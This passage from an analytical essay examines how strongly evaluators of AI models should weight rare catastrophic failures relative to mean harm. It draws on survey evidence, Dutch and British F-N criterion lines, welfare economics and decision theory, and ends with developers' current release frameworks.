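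Itaoka and colleagues (2006) studied how much people would pay to reduce deaths from electricity generation, including nuclear accidents that might kill between 4,000 and 20,000 people. Respondents reacted to the number of deaths an accident would cause and mostly ignored its probability. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe aversion, but it is hard to turn into a value of *γ*. Expected disutility is proportional to probability for any *γ*, so no value of *γ* can describe someone who ignores probability.

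### Framing, fairness, dread and numbness

The wording of a question can reverse which option most people choose. Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem (1981) offers two programmes against an outbreak that is expected to kill 600 people. One leads to 400 deaths for certain, and the other has a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths and a one-third chance of none. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 78% of people chose the gamble, but when it described the same outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result.

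Under power disutility, the gamble is better than the sure option only when *γ* is below 1, because only then is two-thirds of 600^*γ* less than 400^*γ*. The majority's choice therefore implied convex disutility with the "saved" wording and concave disutility with the "die" wording, although the outcomes were identical. In 2001, Druckman tried to remove the effect by stating both the deaths and the lives saved. Then 43% of people chose the sure option, compared with 68% with the "saved" wording and 23% with the "die" wording.

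Harm is arguably a matter of losses, which would make the wording about deaths the relevant one. Fischhoff took that view in 1983 and systematically varied the probabilities and the number of deaths at stake, from 100 to 100,000. At least 70% of people chose the gamble in every version. However, people may choose the gamble in such questions only because it offers a chance to save everyone, while under the sure option a known number of people would die. A comparison of two AI models rarely has this structure, because neither model offers a certain outcome.

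A preference for fairness can also make people's answers look like catastrophe acceptance. Keller and Sarin asked 53 subjects how to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders exposed to a fatal disease. Equal doses would leave each islander with a 10% chance of death. Giving the 50 northerners a double dose would leave them with a 5% chance and the 50 southerners with a 15% chance. All but one of the subjects chose equal doses.

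Rheinberger and Treich classify this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses make the number of deaths more variable. The difference is tiny, with a mean of ten deaths in both cases and a standard deviation of 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones. The subjects were surely responding to the unfairness of giving southerners nothing, since their answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly. The count of 13 results therefore overstates how many studies tested attitudes to disasters.

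Dread may explain why people responded so differently to nuclear accidents and road accidents. Nuclear accidents are rare and individuals have little control over them, whereas drivers face the risk of a crash every day and feel they have some control over it. Responses also depend on experience. When Olivola and Sagara showed people different sets of death tolls before asking the disease question, people's answers varied with the set they had seen.

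Numbness to large numbers has the opposite effect to dread. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found in 1997 that people cared little about how many lives a programme would save when the number at risk was large. If 1,000 deaths feel less than ten times as bad as 100, people will act as if their disutility were concave in deaths. But they may be unable to imagine the difference, and a low exponent would then reflect that inability more than a considered view about the value of lives.

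Blame played a part in Rheinberger's study, where participants said afterwards that they would hold a safety planner responsible for many small accidents but saw a rare large one as chance. People tend to overweight small probabilities in gambles over money, which ought to make them more averse to rare disasters. Rheinberger and Treich suspect that other psychological factors outweighed this tendency in the surveys about deaths.

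### From railways to AI failures

All these choices about deaths were hypothetical, and few respondents had ever made such a decision. They also usually considered the problem in isolation and ignored what each policy would cost. A 2014 experiment by Friedl and colleagues used real money instead, and found that people would pay more to insure against losses that struck them independently of others than against losses that struck everyone together. This fits the surveys, since it suggests that people mind a loss less when others share it. But the experiment concerned people's own money and how they compare with their peers, so it is weak evidence about how they would protect strangers.

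A more serious problem is that most of the studies involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the exponent of 0.84 comes from scenarios with at most six. A severe AI failure might kill far more people, or it might kill no one but disable a payment system or expose millions of medical records, so there is little reason to expect one exponent to fit all of these cases.

A catastrophic AI failure also seems more like a nuclear accident than a car crash, because it would be unfamiliar and its victims could do little to prevent it. If dread explains the difference between those two cases, people might well be catastrophe-averse about AI. That is a guess by analogy, and even a survey that confirmed it would need careful interpretation. Someone who imagines a nuclear accident with 4,000 deaths probably also imagines evacuated towns and contaminated farmland. Those are further harms, so they belong in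 *h* and are not evidence that *D* is convex.

Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, identifies another possible confusion. She describes three risks to a group of 1,000 people:

- Each person faces an independent one-in-1,000 chance of death.
- There is a one-in-ten chance that something exposes the whole group to a one-in-100 risk each.
- There is a one-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies.

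The expected number of deaths is one in every case, and each person has the same overall chance of dying. Someone who prefers the independent risks may do so because they dislike large death tolls, or because they dislike having a single event decide everyone's fate when they could otherwise have some influence over their own. A disutility function based on the number of deaths can represent only the first reason. If people object to AI risks mainly because they have no control over them, raising *γ* would misrepresent their concern.

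### F-N curves and criterion lines

Many regulators of chemical plants and transport routes use an F-N curve to judge the risk of large accidents. For each number of deaths *N*, the curve gives the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people. Engineers draw it with logarithmic scales on both axes and compare it with a criterion line. If the curve rises above the line at any point, the risk is too high or needs special justification.

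A straight criterion line has the formula *F* = *C*/*N*^*α*, where *C* sets its height and *α* its steepness. On a line with slope −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so frequency multiplied by deaths is the same everywhere on the line, as Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines*. With slope −2, such an accident must be a hundred times rarer. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Safety Standards* calls slope −1 "risk neutral" and slope −2 "risk averse", and says the motive for the steeper line is public aversion to large numbers of deaths. In most of the surveys, the public showed no such aversion.

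The Netherlands uses slope −2. Gedeputeerde Staten van Zuid-Holland's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023), a policy rule on permits in the province of South Holland, gives the figures for hazardous sites. For roads, railways and waterways that carry dangerous goods, the national definition in Staatscourant (2012), the Dutch government gazette, allows chances ten times as high as those for hazardous sites at each number of deaths.

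Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed a single point instead of a line in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It would treat an accident with 50 or more deaths at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

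The British limit is a single point, which can't determine a slope. The table's other British values are extended from it with a slope of −1, which HSE assumed in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn. The Dutch value for 50 deaths comes from the Dutch line.

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch reference value, chance per year | British limit with slope −1, chance per year |
|---|---|---|
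| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The Dutch values are numerically a hundred times stricter than the British ones for ten deaths and 10,000 times stricter for 1,000 deaths, but the two criteria are used differently. The British figure is the limit of what HSE would tolerate, and companies below it must still reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The Dutch line is a reference value, and officials may approve a site that exceeds it if they can justify the decision.

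The stated reasons also differ. Gedeputeerde Staten van Zuid-Holland say the Dutch value is ultimately meant to prevent the disruption of society. That sounds like a concern about knock-on damage, which belongs in *h*. In Britain, HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice that inspectors should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when they judge whether a safety measure costs too much. Yet the withdrawn guidance told them to rely on expected deaths, because research had questioned giving large accidents explicit extra weight.

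### Why a slope is not an exponent

A slope of −2 would be evidence that Dutch regulators have a *γ* of 2 if each system had only one size of accident. Suppose models A and B each complete a million runs in a year, and an F-N chart shows amounts of harm in place of deaths. Model A has 10,000 failures of harm 1, and model B has 100 failures of harm 100. Both just touch the same line of slope −1. A line of slope −2 that just touches model A's curve allows only one failure a year of harm 100 or more. Model B has 100 times that many, and its expected squared harm is also 100 times model A's.

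The match between a criterion line and expected disutility disappears when accidents vary in size. Expected disutility adds up the contributions of all accidents, but whether a curve satisfies the criterion depends only on the point where it is highest relative to the line.

Suppose the only possible accident at a chemical plant would kill 100 people and has a chance of 1.1 in ten million a year. The plant exceeds the Dutch reference value by 10%. Suppose also that every possible accident at an oil terminal would kill between 10 and 1,000 people, and that the terminal's curve stays 1% below the Dutch line throughout that range. The terminal meets the reference value, although its expected deaths are about 17 times the plant's and its expected squared deaths about nine times. A regulator who minimised expected disutility with a *γ* of 2 would be far more worried about the terminal.

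Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that criterion lines can lead to unreasonable conclusions of this kind, and also to inconsistent ones. Consistency requires that if two systems are each just tolerable, the pair should be just tolerable against the sum of their limits. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give a counterexample with a limit of 1/*N* accidents a year for each system:

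1. One system has 0.1 accidents a year, each with 10 deaths. Its limit for accidents of that size is 1/10, so it is just tolerable.
2. Another has 0.01 accidents a year, each with 100 deaths. Its limit is 1/100, so it is also just tolerable.
3. The limit for the pair is 2/*N*. Together the systems have 0.11 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, against a limit of 0.2. They have 0.01 with 100 or more deaths, against a limit of 0.02.

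The pair therefore reaches only 55% of its limit at the worst point, although each system alone reaches 100% of its own. If both systems had 50% more accidents, each would fail its own test, but the pair would pass at 82.5% of the joint limit. A company with two plants that are each intolerable could have them judged tolerable by asking for a joint assessment. An AI developer with two risky products could do the same if regulators adopted such lines for AI.

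Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility instead. This removes the inconsistency because expected disutilities and their limits both add across systems, so two systems that are each exactly at their limit are also exactly at their combined limit. Regulators who switched would still have to choose *γ*, and couldn't just use the slope of their old line.

### Which values of gamma the evidence supports

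For everyday accidents with a few deaths, the surveys suggest an exponent slightly below 1. An evaluator who wanted to follow public attitudes could use 0.84. One who attributed the low figure to numbness and blame could instead use 1, which gives the plain mean. With either exponent, model B would rank above the version of model A that fails in 2% of runs, despite model B's severe failures.

The direction of the preference is less certain for rare and dreaded disasters. The French administrators and the respondents to the nuclear survey were averse to catastrophe, which suggests an exponent above 1, but Rheinberger and Treich report no value for either group. The Dutch line also expresses extra concern about large accidents, but we can't read an exponent from its slope, and part of that concern seems to be about social disruption. Severe AI failures probably belong with these cases, so the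 exponent of 0.84 from road accidents would be a poor default for them. An evaluator who chooses 1.24 or 2 can't claim to be applying a measured public preference either. Whether a decision maker should follow such preferences is a separate question, but without them a convex curve has to be justified by argument.

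## What reasons could justify a particular curvature?

A justification for a particular *γ* or *θ* has to explain why a large harm is more than proportionally worse than a small one, and by how much. Some possible reasons are moral claims about many people being harmed together. Others concern the wider damage that large failures do, doubts about the test results, or the decision-maker's own losses.

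### Sunstein's three problems

Rheinberger and Treich quote a thought experiment from a 2007 book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. It describes three environmental problems, each killing 200 people on average. For each problem, the table shows how many certain deaths would be equally bad under power disutility.

| Problem | *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 1.24 | *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people die for certain | 200 | 200 | 200 |
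| 50% chance of 400 deaths | 200 | 229 | 283 |
| One-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths | 200 | 2,900 | 200,000 |

Sunstein would give priority to the last problem. He argues that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. Under power disutility this holds for any *γ* above 1, so the example supports a convex curve but doesn't determine the exponent. It does help rule out some exponents, because an evaluator with a *γ* of 2 would accept almost 200,000 certain deaths to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million, and few people would make that trade.

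The example doesn't test the moral claim alone, because 200 million deaths in one country would also destroy its economy, its government and much of what the survivors depend on. If *h* includes these further harms, mean harm already ranks the last problem as the worst. To isolate the moral claim, we would have to imagine that each of the 200 million deaths causes no more disruption than each of the 200. It is then much less obvious that the larger loss is more than a million times as bad.

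*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives different reasons for extra precaution: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off measures whose benefits lie in the distant future, and the probabilities may be unknown. None of these implies that a death counts for more when others die too, because the first two are reasons to calculate the mean properly and act on it, and the third is about the quality of the evidence.

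In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson asks whether deaths are worse when they occur together. Austria observed two days of national mourning after the Kaprun train disaster killed 155 people, but few people would call the country's 552 road deaths in 2010 a catastrophe. Stefánsson doesn't settle the question, but one of his examples suggests that our judgement depends partly on how we group the deaths. If a higher speed limit caused 155 extra road deaths over four months, we might well regard them as a single catastrophe, because they resulted from one decision. Without a common policy, the same deaths would look like many separate accidents, and that difference in description is a poor reason for giving the victims more weight in the first case.

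### If every life counts equally

The moral case for the mean has two premises. The first is that a death is equally bad for the person who dies, however many others die. The second is that the badness of an outcome is the sum of how bad it is for each person. If both are true, disutility is proportional to the number of deaths, so *γ* is 1.

*The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) compares two policies for a group of *N* people. Under one, exactly one person dies, and each person is equally likely to be the victim. Under the other, there is a one-in-*N* chance that everyone dies. Utilitarianism, a standard theory of social welfare that adds up people's welfare, is indifferent between them.

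The same is true of the usual forms of prioritarianism, which give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Prioritarians use a concave function of welfare, but they apply it to each person separately and then add up the results. Adler, Hammitt and Treich explain in the 2012 version of their paper that, with such a sum, it makes no difference whether a person dies when many others die or when few do.

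To get catastrophe aversion, Adler and colleagues have to apply a concave function to the group's total welfare, which is the same step as applying a convex *D* to total harm. Doing so means rejecting the second premise, because the badness of an outcome is no longer a sum over people.

Rheinberger and Treich point out that approaches of this kind violate the Pareto principle, according to which an option that everyone prefers is better. Suppose one option kills exactly one of 100 people at random, so each person has a 1% risk of death. The other has a 0.5% chance of killing all 100 and otherwise kills nobody, so everyone is safer under it. But with *γ* at 1.24, 100 deaths are about 300 times as bad as one, so the second option has an expected disutility of about 1.5, against 1 for the first. The evaluator would therefore choose the first option, even though everyone's risk of death is twice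 as high.

Evaluators can therefore check an exponent by asking how much extra risk they would impose on every member of the group to prevent them all from dying together. A *γ* of 1.24 implies accepting up to about three times the risk, and a *γ* of 2 up to a hundred times.

People who consider only their own chances may overlook what disappears with the whole group, such as a language or a way of life. A defender of convex disutility can appeal to this, but it is an additional loss, which the evaluator could include in *h*. The Pareto objection still applies to any extra weight that remains once *h* is complete.

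Giving up the sum over people has another cost. The welfare of people whom a decision doesn't affect can now change which option is better, as unrelated losses can under a power curve. Exponential disutility avoids this if those losses are independent, and so does a welfare function that Rheinberger and Treich take from Bommier and Zuber. If being alive counts as 1 and being dead as 0, the function for *N* people and *d* deaths is

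(1 − (1 − *ε*)^(*N* − *d*)) / *ε*.

With *ε* between 0 and 1, this ranks risks the same way as exponential disutility with *θ* = −ln(1 − *ε*). An evaluator who accepts catastrophe aversion but wants to ignore unaffected people therefore has a moral reason to prefer the exponential form to the power form, though the argument doesn't determine the value of *θ*.

### Keeney's conflict between fairness and catastrophe aversion

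Fairness can be a reason to choose an exponent below 1. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a preference for spreading risk equally between people conflicts with catastrophe aversion. An example with two people shows the conflict. The first two rows below and the two coin tosses come from an example in Stefánsson's survey.

| Option | Both die | Exactly one dies | Nobody dies | Expected deaths | Expected squared deaths |
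|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann dies for certain | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann and Bob each face an independent 50% risk | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1 | 1.5 |
| A coin toss decides which of them dies | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A coin toss decides whether both die | 50% | 0 | 50% | 1 | 2 |

Exposing Ann and another person to independent risks is fairer than letting Ann die for certain, but both could then die. An evaluator who squares the number of deaths therefore prefers to let Ann die.

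The same thing happens whenever the risks are independent. Suppose Ann dies with probability *p*₁ and Bob with a lower probability *p*₂, so both die with probability *p*₁*p*₂. Shifting an amount of risk *δ* from Ann to Bob changes this probability to (*p*₁ − *δ*)(*p*₂ + *δ*), a difference of *δ*(*p*₁ − *p*₂ − *δ*), which is positive as long as the shift narrows the gap between their risks. Expected deaths stay the same, so with a convex curve the larger chance that both die makes the fairer option worse. Keeney concluded that anyone whose utility depends on the number of deaths, and who prefers equal risks, must be risk-prone about that number, which means *D* must be concave in harm.

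But the conflict between sharing risk equally and avoiding catastrophe depends on the risks being independent, which is a doubtful assumption for catastrophes. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, start with two people who face independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, which give a 1/8 chance that both die. They then give each person a risk of 3/8. The chance of a double death falls to zero if the two can never die together, which makes the new arrangement both fairer and less catastrophic, but it rises to 3/8 if they always die together. How the risks are linked can therefore affect the chance of catastrophe more than how equally people share them.

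The first and third rows of the table show a deeper problem with using fairness to choose *γ*. Tossing a coin is fairer to Ann than choosing her in advance, but exactly one person dies either way. Any function of the number of deaths therefore gives both options the same value, whatever its curvature. An evaluator who cares about fair shares of risk needs a separate measure, such as the highest risk that any group of users faces, rather than a lower *γ*.

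Some people also value sharing the same fate. In *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008) describe a sinking boat with four passengers and a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can hold a lottery for the two places, or let all four board with a 50% chance that the lifeboat sinks. Each passenger has a 50% chance of survival either way. Expected squared deaths are 4 with the lottery and 8 if everyone boards, so catastrophe aversion favours the lottery. Someone who thinks it fairer for the passengers to live or die together would let all four board. Gajdos and colleagues add that people care about how many others die with them and would rather not die alone, which the number of deaths again does not capture.

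### Damage that spreads

Large failures do damage beyond their direct victims. They may exhaust the capacity to recover, destroy trust or cause irreversible losses. This is a more practical reason to give them extra weight, but these effects belong in *h*. An evaluator who also uses them to justify a convex curve counts them twice.

Suppose one of model B's failures does direct harm of 100 and causes disruption that adds another 200. A failure that does direct harm of 1 causes no such disruption.

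| Harm entered for the large failure | Exponent | Small failures judged equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm only, 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Direct harm and disruption, 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Direct harm only, 100 | 1.24 | about 300 |
| Direct harm and disruption, 300 | 1.24 | about 1,180 |

The second and third rows are two ways of allowing for the same disruption. The last row allows for it twice and makes the failure look nearly four times as bad as it is. That row would be correct only if the evaluator had a further reason for extra weight and had chosen 1.24 with the disruption already included. An evaluator who thinks one failure with *total* harm of 300 is no worse than 300 separate failures of harm 1 has no reason left to use a convex curve.

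Including the damage in *h* is usually better than leaving it to the curve, because evidence can then correct the estimate. Suppose a region has 200 spare hospital beds, and an injured person suffers harm of 1 with a bed and 5 without one. A failure that injures 100 people does harm of 100, while one that injures 1,000 does harm of 200 + 800 × 5 = 4,200. An evaluator who counts only injuries could match the 4,200 by raising the number of injuries to a power of about 1.21, but the same exponent would put the smaller failure at 260 instead of 100. The actual relationship bends sharply at 200 patients, and the bend moves if the region adds beds or if another accident has already filled them.

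Wider effects don't always make concentrated harm worse. Rheinberger and Treich cite a 1968 example by Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly on one or more of four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they split up, one family member dies for certain and three are bereaved. If they fly together, there is a one-in-four chance that all four die, but none of them will be bereaved. Expected deaths are 1 in both cases. If each bereavement counts as a tenth of a death, mean harm is 1.3 for splitting up and 1 for flying together. In Stefánsson's example, wider effects do make it worse for Ann and Bob to die together if they are the only two doctors in a remote village. A single exponent can't represent both examples, but a list of who suffers what can.

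Loss of trust is harder to measure. After a notorious failure, people may stop using AI tools that were helping them, and the lost benefits count as harm. However, the loss of trust depends on publicity at least as much as on the size of the failure, and many small failures can also destroy trust. If the tool is dangerous, people are better off not trusting it.

Irreversible harm differs from temporary harm mainly in how long it lasts. A week without electricity and the permanent loss of a town should have very different values of *h*, even if both begin with the same number of people losing power. An irreversible mistake also prevents people from using what they learn later. Stefánsson discusses postponing a decision, or choosing an option that leaves room to adapt, as responses to this kind of uncertainty. The ability to change course is a reason to compare deciding now with deciding later,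 but it doesn't imply a higher *γ* for two options that are equally hard to reverse.

### Distrust of the test results

An evaluator who accepts the plain mean as the right moral standard may still doubt the probabilities used to calculate it. The exponential CE can also be interpreted as accounting for this doubt, because it equals the highest expected harm over alternative distributions, after subtracting a penalty from each for how far it departs from the tested one.

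Let *pᵢ* be the tested probability of harm *hᵢ*, and *qᵢ* its probability under some alternative. Relative entropy measures how far the alternative is from the tested distribution. It is the sum Σ *qᵢ* ln(*qᵢ*/*pᵢ*), which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Then

CE = the maximum over *q* of { Σ *qᵢhᵢ* − (1/*θ*) Σ *qᵢ* ln(*qᵢ*/*pᵢ*) }.

The first sum is expected harm under the alternative, and the second is its relative entropy. Without the deduction, the maximum would be the worst case. The deduction for departing from the test is large when *θ* is small, which keeps the result near the tested mean, and it shrinks as *θ* grows.

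The alternative that gives the maximum multiplies each tested probability by exp(*θhᵢ*) and rescales the results to add up to 1:

*qᵢ** = *pᵢ* exp(*θhᵢ*) / E[exp(*θh*)].

Substituting *pᵢ* = *qᵢ** E[exp(*θh*)] / exp(*θhᵢ*) into the expression in braces shows why. The expression becomes the exponential CE, (1/*θ*) ln E[exp(*θh*)], minus 1/*θ* times the relative entropy of *q* from *q**. That relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *q**. The calculation gives the following results for model B.

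| *θ* | Failure rate under *q** | Expected harm under *q** | Deduction | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027% | 0.0272 | 0.0100 | 0.0172 |
| 0.05 | 1.46% | 1.46 | 1.17 | 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 68.8% | 68.8 | 57.1 | 11.64 |

The second column makes a value of *θ* easier to judge. With *θ* at 0.1, the evaluator is guarding against a model that fails in 69% of runs instead of 0.01%. Such a model would fail about 6,900 times in a test of 10,000 runs, so if the test found one failure, sampling error can't justify this *θ*. The evaluator could justify it only if they believed that real use might be completely different from the test, for instance because attackers would trigger the failure constantly.

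The formula also offers a possible way to set *θ* from evidence. While failures remain rare, *q** multiplies their rate by about exp(*θh*). If the evaluator thinks the true rate could be up to *m* times the tested rate, the matching value is *θ* = ln(*m*)/*h*, and the CE is about (*m* − 1)/ln(*m*) times mean harm. The table below uses *h* = 100 and a tested failure rate of one in 10,000. Its last two rows use the forecasting errors that Williams and colleagues found when they compared simulated conversations with real ones.

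| Evidence about the error | Factor *m* | *θ* | CE of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper limit after 100 failures in a million runs | 1.18 | 0.0017 | 0.0109 |
| 95% upper limit after one failure in 10,000 runs | 4.7 | 0.0156 | 0.024 |
| Median forecasting error | 1.5 | 0.0041 | 0.0123 |
| Largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 | 21 | 0.030 | 0.066 |

All these CEs are above the mean of 0.01 but far below 11.64. The first two rows show that if the reason for *θ* is sampling error, *θ* should fall as the test grows. A moral aversion to catastrophes would give no reason to change *θ* after another million runs. An evaluator who publishes a value of *θ* should therefore say which reason justifies it.

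A single *θ* implies very different degrees of distrust for different harms. With *θ* at 0.0156, *q** raises the odds of a failure, relative to a harmless run, by 1.6% for a harm of 1 and by a factor of nearly six million for a harm of 1,000. Tests measure severe failures less well than mild ones, so some extra distrust is reasonable, but no track record of forecasts supports this much. When failures vary greatly in size, it is better to adjust each probability separately and then take the mean.

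The formula also doesn't account for failures that the test missed. If the tested probability of some harm is zero, any alternative distribution that gives that harm a positive probability has infinite relative entropy, so the maximum excludes that distribution. The evaluator has to add missing scenarios to the tested distribution before applying the formula. If the evaluator has already set their probabilities cautiously high, raising *θ* because of the same doubt counts the caution twice.

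A simpler method is the maxmin rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler, which Stefánsson describes for cases where only a range of probabilities is known. If the chance of a climate catastrophe is between 10% and 20%, for example, the decision maker judges each option by its lowest expected utility across that range. Model B's failure rate could be as high as 4.7 in 10,000, which gives an expected harm of 0.047, about twice the CE of 0.024. Stefánsson considers the rule arguably too cautious and mentions a version that also gives some weight to the best case. The rule's advantage for AI tests is that readers can dispute the range directly, without first working out what *θ* implies.

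### The developer's own losses

A company may want to give severe failures extra weight because one could bankrupt it. Bankruptcy costs more than the damages that trigger it, since the company also loses its future profits. This makes the company's losses convex in damages, but only up to some level of damages.

Suppose harm is measured in money and a developer has assets of 20 and expected future profits worth 30. It must pay for the damage it causes, but limited liability means that its owners can't lose more than the company has.

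| Harm done by a failure | Cost to the developer's owners |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 50 |

Between 10 and 20, doubling the harm multiplies the cost by five. Above 20 the cost stops rising, because the company is already bankrupt and the victims bear the rest. Model A costs the owners an average of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 per run, and model B costs them 0.0001 × 50 = 0.005. Although the two models have the same mean harm, the owners would save money by releasing B instead of A. They would also have no financial reason to prevent a failure of harm 100 from becoming one of harm 10,000.

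The risk of ruin is a good reason for the developer to set a convex curve for its own accounts, but a poor basis for judging harm to the public, because it stops applying exactly where failures become catastrophic. Losing a useful company does harm society, but the size of that harm depends on what customers and staff lose, which has no particular connection with the owners' 30.

Compulsory insurance can correct some of the distortion. If an insurer covered all damage and charged owners the expected claims, they would face the mean damage, 0.01 per run for either model, and B would lose its advantage. A regulator would still need a separate reason to give severe failures more weight than the mean does.

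### Rabin's warning about small stakes

An evaluator without a decisive argument might ask people about failures small enough to imagine, fit a curve to their answers and extend it to catastrophes. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this method can give badly wrong answers. He considered someone who maximises expected utility and, at every level of wealth, refuses a coin toss that would lose $100 or win $110. That person must also refuse a coin toss that would lose $1,000 or win any amount, however large.

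The reasoning carries over to harm. Suppose a software update is equally likely to cause 10 extra units of harm or to prevent 11, and an evaluator would refuse it however much harm the model was otherwise going to cause. Let that harm be *x*. Refusing means that

*D*(*x* + 10) − *D*(*x*) > *D*(*x*) − *D*(*x* − 11).

Disutility must rise more over the next 10 units of harm than over the previous 11, so the curve must be at least 10% steeper on average over the later stretch. Because the curve is convex, its slope at *x* + 10 is then at least 1.1 times its slope at *x* − 11. The slope therefore grows by at least 10% with every 21 units of harm, and over 2,100 units it grows by a factor of at least 1.1^100, which is nearly 14,000. An evaluator with a mild and apparently sensible caution about small updates must then treat one more unit of harm in a large disaster as thousands of times worse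 than in a small one.

The conclusion depends on the evaluator refusing the update at every level of *x*. An evaluator with exponential disutility who refuses it at one level must refuse it at every level, so the argument applies in full. Power disutility largely avoids the conclusion. With *γ* at 1.24, an evaluator refuses the update only while *x* is below about 27 and accepts it in larger disasters.

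People may also refuse small gambles for reasons that have nothing to do with disasters. Stefánsson gives the example of someone who feels the pain of losing $100 more strongly than the joy of winning $200. That reaction to a single gain or loss is weak evidence of how much worse 1,000 deaths are than 100. It is therefore safer to ask people about failures as severe as those the decision concerns, even though they find such questions harder to answer.

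### Chichilnisky's objection to expected utility

Rabin's argument implies that curves fitted to small harms may give disasters far too much weight. Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, argues by contrast that expected utility gives rare catastrophes too little weight. She proves that if one option has higher expected utility than another, there is some probability below which no event can reverse the ranking, whatever its outcome.

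Her proof assumes that utility has limits, so no outcome is infinitely bad. Suppose an evaluator squares harm but counts any harm above 1,000 as 1,000. Model A has an expected squared harm of 0.01 and model B of 1, a gap of 0.99. An extra catastrophe with probability *p* can add at most *p* × 1,000,000 to A's expected squared harm, so it can't reverse the ranking unless *p* is about one in a million or more. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, similarly find that expected utility limits the share of utility that a society may give up to avert a catastrophe, and that this limit is proportional to the catastrophe's probability.

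The proof fails without a cap. Under plain squared harm, even a one-in-a-billion catastrophe would make A worse than B if its harm exceeded about 31,500. An arbitrarily unlikely event can therefore decide the ranking if someone imagines it to be bad enough. Weitzman's dismal theorem is an extreme case of this problem. Evaluators have to accept either this problem or a cap that makes some probabilities irrelevant. A cap at least makes the choice visible, and they can calculate which probabilities it excludes.

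Chichilnisky proposes a weighted sum of expected utility and a second term that responds to events of arbitrarily small probability. The second term is difficult to apply because it gives no weight to any finite set of states, so no entry in a finite list of test results and scenarios would affect it. Her practical example is an electricity company that maximises the average power it delivers while minimising the chance of a blackout. That rule is workable, but it is still a form of expected utility, because subtracting a fixed penalty whenever a blackout occurs would give the same result.

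Some people will still object that expected utility allows catastrophes to be traded off against ordinary benefits at all. As Stefánsson (2021) notes in *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, it implies that a small enough risk of human extinction is worth taking for a 0.1% rise in world output. He answers that people regularly accept small risks of death for modest benefits, such as when they cross a road to pick up a $10 note. He argues that someone who accepts such trade-offs in easy cases can't consistently refuse them for catastrophes, given transitive preferences and a weak principle about trade-offs. An evaluator who agrees still has to say how small the risk must be, which depends on both the curve and how much harm extinction represents.

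## How could a release decision use a certainty equivalent?

A developer could set a maximum CE and release only models below it, or use CEs to choose between candidate models. Either use would depart from current practice, in which release criteria mostly concern a model's capabilities and safeguards.

### How developers decide now

Most developers rely on capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). These are levels of ability, for example at finding security flaws, that trigger some response. Some developers stop a release if a model reaches a threshold, while others set successively higher thresholds, each of which requires stronger safeguards.

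OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, commits the company not to deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks of severe harm. OpenAI (2026) still called this framework its foundation in May, when it published a separate document on Californian and European rules. In September, *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and did not withhold the model.

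The word "sufficiently" is vague. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the 2025 version for leaving it very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI also reserved the option to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk did not increase. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

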